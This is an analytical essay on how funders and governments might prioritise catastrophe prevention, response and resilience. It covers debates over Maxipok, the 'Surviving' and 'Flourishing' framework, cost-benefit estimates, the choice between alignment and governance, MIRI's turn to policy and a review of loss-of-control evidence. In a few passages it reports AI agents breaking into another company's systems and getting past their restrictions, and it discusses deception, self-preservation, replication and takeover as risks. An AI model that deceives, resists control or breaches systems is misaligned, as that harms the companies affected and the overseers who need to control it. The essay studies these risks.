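Most of the evidence about which societies recover well comes from smaller disasters. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues consider effective governance critical because a society without it cannot use its other advantages. They cite studies of the cold period that began in 536, when societies with broad political participation fared better, and of the Justinian plague, when political adaptation and a lack of infighting helped recovery. They found no country resilient to every kind of catastrophe. Even Australia,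 which did best, would need international trade. These findings are suggestive at most, because sixth-century societies did not depend on electricity and the review included any factor that even one document linked to resilience.

Helping survivors recover can lower the risk of extinction as well as providing an aftermath payoff. Suppose 1 per cent of global catastrophes kill everyone directly and 20 per cent cause a collapse. If one collapse in five is permanent and ends in extinction, e is 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.05, the 5 per cent used earlier. Preparations that halved the share of collapses that are permanent would cut e to 3 per cent and p from 0.001 to 0.0006. Such preparations might include printed manuals and rules about who governs if the capital is destroyed.

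### Whether to favour the earlier defences

Vasco Grilo, a co-author of the nuclear winter study, thinks spending on the three defences should be judged by the value of the lives it saves, including their long-term effects, rather than only by its effect on extinction. Societies need the earlier defences far more often, because small catastrophes are more common than enormous ones. He therefore expects governments should spend more on prevention than on response, and more on response than on resilience.

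In the running example, suppose a contained outbreak kills 10 million people, a global one that humanity survives kills a billion, and extinction kills eight billion. Halving c, g or e lowers the risk of extinction by the same amount. But in expectation, halving c saves about 13.9 million lives, halving g saves 13.4 million, and halving e saves only 3.5 million.

Cotton-Barratt largely accepted the point, replying that the paper was explicitly about extinction and that society should lean further towards response, and especially prevention, because they also serve many other values. But he questioned whether Grilo's method, which works through changes in population, was a good way to estimate effects on extinction. Grilo answered that estimating those effects was not necessarily his aim, and that anyone who thinks preventing extinction is especially important can give more weight to lives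 saved in the worst catastrophes.

The right balance of spending therefore depends on what would be lost in an extinction besides the lives of people now alive. If that includes the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives in Bostrom's estimate, halving any of the three factors saves about five trillion lives in expectation, and a difference of ten million hardly matters. Grilo's argument is much stronger for a government that mainly serves its present citizens.

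The objection is also stronger against refuges than against emergency food. A refuge for 150 people saves almost nobody unless everyone else dies. But in the same example, food plans that cut the deaths in a survivable global catastrophe from a billion to 500 million would save 9.5 million lives in expectation, even if they left e unchanged. The plans may also be cheap. Rivers and colleagues assume that $30 million to $300 million of technical preparation and planning would make a reasonably successful expansion of emergency foods possible.

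## How the positions change what gets funded first

Someone who counts 10<sup>16</sup> future lives and someone who counts only the people alive today may fund different projects, even if they agree about the size of every risk. People who count future lives may follow Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Bostrom had earlier written that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for people who want the greatest total well-being and are neutral about risk. A foundation that followed Maxipok would judge a treaty on dangerous laboratories only by how far it lowered the chance of existential catastrophe, and would give it no credit for making ordinary medical research more reliable.

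### Whether nearly all futures are very good or worthless

Ignoring the benefits of improving worlds that avoid catastrophe does little harm if those worlds are all worth about the same. Suppose a catastrophe leaves a value of 0 and every other future is worth between 98 and 100. Preventing the catastrophe then gains about 100, while improving a surviving world gains at most 2. If surviving worlds instead range from 5 to 100, improving one could matter almost as much as preventing the catastrophe.

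In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi call the assumption behind Maxipok "Dichotomy". Under this assumption, almost all possible futures are either close to zero value or very good, and no policy could produce anything in between. Bostrom himself said the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply in this way.

One reason to believe Dichotomy is that any society good enough to survive might keep improving until it was close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this. An immortal dictator might learn what was morally right and not care, or deliberately avoid finding out. A defender could reply that very rich people run out of things to want for themselves and spend the rest of their money on moral goals. But those goals may be mistaken, and some selfish desires never run out, as when many people each want to be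 the richest.

Dichotomy might also hold if there were a limit to how good a future could be. A hundred billion people living happily and at peace may seem close to that limit. But there does not seem to be a limit to how bad a future could be, since a hell with ten times as many victims is plausibly ten times as bad. Bad futures would then differ enormously in how bad they are, and the most useful policy might be one that made a terrible future less terrible. Even a tiny chance of a hell spanning many star systems could outweigh every good future, which would be an argument against survival.

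A third possibility is that the best use of resources is more than a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, so a society that missed it would achieve almost none of the possible value. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but they point out that even if true it would not establish Dichotomy, because different groups may divide the resources between them. If a group that used its share in the best way held 30 per cent of the resources, the future would have roughly 30 per cent of its possible value, and a policy that raised the share to 31 per cent would be worth having.

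Another defence of Maxipok is that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects, because the effects of everything else fade over thousands of years. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. For example, a dictator who secured power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and during those years acquire AI that could enforce the regime indefinitely. The defence also has an implausible implication. If only the end of civilisation had lasting effects, there would be no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover, since the machines would carry on a civilisation of their own.

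They would replace Maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Many are questions of governance, such as who controls advanced AI and how states divide resources in space.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum raised several objections to *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt says it makes no sense to call Maxipok false, because it is a heuristic and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other heuristics people might adopt. He accepts that Maxipok sometimes fails, but says MacAskill and Assadi show only that better actions exist, not that people who looked for them would do better on average.

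Cotton-Barratt also finds a weaker version of Dichotomy more plausible. He suggests that most things that could become locked in and move humanity away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10 per cent as good as it would otherwise have been. They would therefore count as existential catastrophes, which Maxipok already supports preventing.

Another commenter questioned the argument about divided resources, saying that if thousands of groups each had a share, their successes and failures would average out and hardly anyone could influence the total. A third saw a practical advantage in Maxipok, because the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

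These replies support Maxipok as a way to search for good projects and as something rivals can agree on, but they do not justify a foundation in rejecting a project it has found to have a large trajectory payoff on the grounds that the project does not lower existential risk. In the "Strong World Government" case, a funder who knew the numbers and still followed Maxipok would be making a mistake, and Cotton-Barratt's point about heuristics does not justify that choice.

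### Surviving and flourishing

If surviving worlds vary in value, a funder needs some idea of how much they could be improved. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) compares the scale of two problems, surviving and flourishing. "Surviving" is the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid that loss, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. The best feasible future is roughly what people would achieve if things went better than in 9,999 out of 10,000 possible cases.

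MacAskill's illustration puts Surviving at 80 per cent and Flourishing at 10 per cent, figures he says are close to his own view. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10 per cent of the best feasible value, a gain of 2 per cent of that value. Raising Flourishing to 100 per cent would gain 0.8 × 90, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. Raising it only to 12.5 per cent would gain as much as eliminating the risk.

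If S is Surviving and F is Flourishing, both as fractions of 1, the ratio is

S(1 − F) / [(1 − S)F]

The first three rows of the table are MacAskill's. The other two apply the same formula to people who disagree with him.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect Flourishing, relative to certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times |
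| 10% | 10% | equal |
| 80% | 90% | 0.44 times |

The comparison therefore depends heavily on both estimates. Someone who thinks humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving sees no difference in scale, and someone who expects survivors to build a nearly ideal world should put survival first.

Scale is also only part of the case, because no funder can buy a complete solution to either problem. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk of catastrophe, raising survival from 80 to 82 per cent, would be worth 0.2 per cent of the best feasible value. A rival programme would match it by raising Flourishing from 10 to 10.25 per cent, but no one has a reliable way of telling whether a constitutional reform or a treaty on space would produce even so small an increase. MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view, and concludes only that the two kinds of work have roughly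 similar priority.

He also thinks work on flourishing is more neglected than work on survival, because most people already have selfish reasons to avoid a catastrophe in their lifetimes, while few have reason to worry that a pleasant future could have been much better. He mostly suggests governance projects, such as preventing a small group from gaining too much power and improving decisions about space and the rights of digital beings. He adds that obligations to people alive today generally favour survival, and that his argument doesn't require ignoring those obligations.

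### What prevention is worth to people alive today

A government can have reason to spend much more on prevention even if it places no value on the distant future. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. It defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. From Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, Shulman and Thornley calculate a risk of at least 17 per cent over a century, or about 1.85 per cent over a decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years would be about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

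They propose measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They estimate that about $300 billion would go to biosecurity, including vaccines, protective equipment and a network for detecting new pathogens in wastewater. Reducing nuclear risk would take no more than $10 billion, and AI safety research and governance perhaps $10 billion. Arms control, inspections and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention are therefore among the cheapest items.

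If these measures cut the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, they would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the measures would be worth $517 billion even without counting the benefits to later generations.

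Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the costs. If the calculation also uses the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

The size of the cut is the weakest part of the calculation because it rests on judgment. A cut of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter of the decade's risk. That is a lot to expect from measures whose effects experts still dispute, particularly for nuclear weapons. But the measures would break even on the cautious assumptions with a cut of about 0.06 points. The pandemic measures have firmer support. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic from 1 to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost.

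None of this depends on whether the catastrophe would be reversible. An American who dies in a nuclear war counts the same whether the survivors rebuild or die out. A policy that puts overwhelming weight on future generations would go much further. Under it, governments might pay researchers to give up slightly risky work, or build underground colonies cut off from the rest of the world, and cut pensions and medical care to pay for them. Shulman and Thornley argue that voters would reject such a policy, and that one guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. They would still have governments fund refuges, as far as citizens are willing to pay for them.

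### Problems with very large estimates

The case for going further usually rests on very large numbers of future lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that common ways of counting those lives inflate the value of prevention. He accepts for the sake of argument that creating happy lives is good and criticises only the arithmetic.

Multiplying Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives by a small reduction in risk gives an enormous number, but his figure assumes that humanity lasts a billion years. Preventing a disaster this century does not guarantee that, because another may come in a later century. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need an extinction risk below about two in a million per century. Many writers who worry about existential risk put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent.

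Including the continuing risk greatly lowers the estimates. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to last only about four more centuries, and Bostrom's population of a billion would produce about four billion future lives instead of 10<sup>16</sup>. In the earlier example of an engineered virus, the expected number of lives saved by halving the risk of extinction falls from five trillion to about two million, or to about 50 million if the continuing risk is 1 per cent per century.

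Thorstad applies the correction to Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's well-known estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1 per cent of its level. In the version with the highest biological risk, they estimated that the programme would cost between 13 cents and $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad assumes that the programme affects only the present century and that total risk stays at 20 per cent per century, which raises the cost to between $250 and $1,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so a donor choosing between the two would now favour the charities. In the version with the lowest biological risk, the cost rises to between $60,000 and $3.1 million.

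Governments generally pay much more than $100 to save a year of life, so $1,000 would still be a bargain for a health ministry. The correction mainly affects donors who can give anywhere in the world, and it leaves Shulman and Thornley's argument intact.

Population forecasts lower the estimates again. If fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, as one projection Thorstad cites assumes, no more than 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. The number of lives lost to extinction would then be less than five times the number of people alive today. Thorstad admits that nobody can forecast fertility over centuries with confidence, and he leaves out digital minds, which could be far more numerous.

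The argument implies that if risk stays high, each rescue is worth less, because the next disaster will probably undo it. This runs against the common view that high risk is a reason to work on prevention. The exception is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a very low level. Thorstad is sceptical of this hypothesis, which he discusses mostly in other work.

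Lasting institutions could help to lower the risk of an irreversible catastrophe in every later century. If that risk fell from 20 to 1 per cent per century, humanity could expect about 99 more centuries instead of four. A durable treaty that helped achieve this would be worth far more than a one-off reduction of the same size, and it would also increase the value of preventing disasters in the meantime. But many treaties have lapsed within decades, so this is a lot to expect from any treaty.

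### Technical work and governance on AI

With AI, funders also have to choose between alignment research and work on laws and institutions. The difficulty of alignment affects both this choice and which kind of governance is useful.

If alignment is very hard, the most useful rules are those that slow or stop development until researchers solve it. If it is easy, the main dangers come from how people use AI. An AI system that reliably does what its owner wants will do so even if the owner is a terrorist or a would-be dictator, so the priority shifts to preventing misuse, war and the concentration of power.

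Suppose a government can afford either limits on AI development, which would halve the risk of catastrophe from systems that escape control, or rules against misuse, which would halve the risk from people who misuse them. To use invented figures, if alignment is hard, the first risk might be 16 per cent and the second 4 per cent, so limits on development would remove 8 percentage points of risk and rules against misuse only 2. If alignment is easy, the risks might be 2 and 8 per cent, so the limits would remove 1 point and the rules 4. Two people who both put governance first can therefore want quite different laws if they disagree about how hard alignment is.

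In a forum debate about putting governance ahead of alignment research, one participant argued that alignment had proved much easier than people expected in 2015, because language models could reason about being shut down but did not resist it by default, and they generally did what users meant. Another replied that those models could barely pursue goals, so nobody should have expected them to resist. The Hugging Face attack gives some support to the second view, because OpenAI's agents could by then pursue goals for long enough to break into another company's systems, but it does not settle how hard alignment will be.

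### Why MIRI turned to policy

MIRI spent most of its history on technical research. It began to shift towards policy and communications in mid-2023 and announced the change in early 2024, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an agenda from MIRI's technical governance team. MIRI explained in its newsletter that it had become increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

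Pessimism about alignment does not automatically favour governance, because governance that only gets developers to use a technical solution becomes less valuable as that solution becomes less likely. In the earlier example, avoiding catastrophe required both a solution and governance good enough to make developers use it. If the chance of a solution is 5 per cent, adding 10 percentage points to the chance of good governance raises the chance of success by 0.5 points. If the chance of a solution is 1 per cent, the same improvement adds only 0.1 points.

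A halt, like the ban in that example, keeps its value because it does not require a solution first. MIRI's change of strategy therefore makes sense if MIRI believes both that further research will achieve little in the time available and that a halt is possible.

Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch" first: the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development whenever they decide to. They argue that even people who doubt the danger from misaligned AI should want this, because it would also help against terrorism and other threats. They rate a halt as low in risk of lost control, misuse and war, and medium in risk of harmful lock-in. They rate the present light-touch approach as high in risk of lost control and misuse. They rate a national project in which the United States races to dominate AI as high in all of these risks except misuse.

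These ratings come from people who already favour a halt, and Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be difficult to achieve and is not a complete strategy. Researchers might need decades to make it safe to resume. Many of the agenda's roughly 400 research questions are technical, such as how to monitor chips or detect a hidden data centre. An engineer who works on them is doing both governance and technical research, so funders face a less stark choice between the two.

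Readers of MIRI's (2024) strategy update on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the practical problem that the institute had probably recruited its staff for technical ability, and policy work needs different skills. At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) reported that it had enough money for about two years. A small organisation may therefore do better to keep doing what it is good at, even if it thinks the world should spend more on something else.

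MIRI regards extinction as both likely and irreversible, and for that reason it moved its money towards governance, which is the opposite of what the four-step argument implies. This does not show that a halt is achievable or that MIRI is right about the danger.

### How strong the evidence on loss of control is

A regulator that must also deal with fraud, discrimination and cyberattacks will want better evidence than MIRI's conviction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 recent studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Three of the reviewers independently rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered all of it, and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory.

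The review rates loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability. It gives six of the properties the same label, including strategic deception and self-preservation. The evidence on autonomous replication was mixed. The balance of evidence on situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was weakly negative. No study scored well on whether its results would hold in real use.

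This verdict does not contradict MIRI, which relies mainly on theoretical arguments about much more capable systems. Uuk and colleagues say they have not refuted those arguments. They also searched for studies only up to August 2025, so the systems they cover are at least a generation old. The Hugging Face attack partly fills a gap in the laboratory studies, because the agents damaged a real company. It is evidence that AI systems can get past the restrictions on them, but much weaker evidence that they would try to keep power over people.

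The advice to regulators with limited resources is to give loss of control attention in proportion to the evidence, without dismissing it or taking money from risks with stronger evidence. Uuk and colleagues recommend steady investment in realistic tests, independent evaluators and incident reporting. They would prioritize tests of whether a system actually deceives people over tests that ask it about itself. Some of this work also helps guard against criminal misuse, because a system that is good at persuasion or at copying itself is useful to criminals.

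A regulator who waits for strong evidence may wait too long. Researchers cannot responsibly release a dangerous system to test whether anyone can regain control of it, so strong evidence about the worst cases may never exist. Uuk and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to demand the same standard of evidence for every kind of risk. They also say that monitoring after release is necessary but insufficient, since people might be unable to detect the most severe incidents or recover from them. Their advice to invest in testing is sound if there is time to act on the results. But if the point of no return may be only a few years away, governments should now also fund the means to halt development.

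### Matching beliefs to spending

Much of the disagreement about funding comes from different beliefs about how likely survival is, whether usable warnings will come, and which problems people can make progress on. The table lists the spending each belief most supports. A funder who holds several of these beliefs has reason to divide the money.

| Belief | What to fund first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
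| Survival is likely, but surviving worlds will fall far short of the best | Institutions that spread power, and better decisions about space and digital beings | There is more room to improve the future than to save it |
| Survival is likely, and surviving worlds will be close to the best | Preventing existential catastrophe | Little else could lose so much |
| Catastrophe is likely, but states could agree to prevent it | Treaties, verification and the means to halt development | Even a small chance of agreement is worth a great deal |
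| Catastrophe is likely, and states will not agree | Technical safety research, and emergency food where people could survive | These need less cooperation |
| Usable warnings will come in time | Testing, incident reporting and draft laws | Governments can act once they know more |
| Warnings will be unclear or come too late | Licences, limits and working shutdown methods | Rules have to be ready before the danger appears |
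| Alignment is hard, but researchers could solve it with more time | A slowdown together with alignment research | Each makes the other more valuable |
| Alignment is easy | Rules against misuse and the concentration of power | The main danger comes from the people who control AI |
| The risk of extinction will stay high for centuries | Lasting institutions, and policies that also help people now | A later disaster may undo a single success |
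| Only people alive today count | Vaccines, disease surveillance and arms control that pass a cost-benefit test | These can be worth their cost without any future generations |
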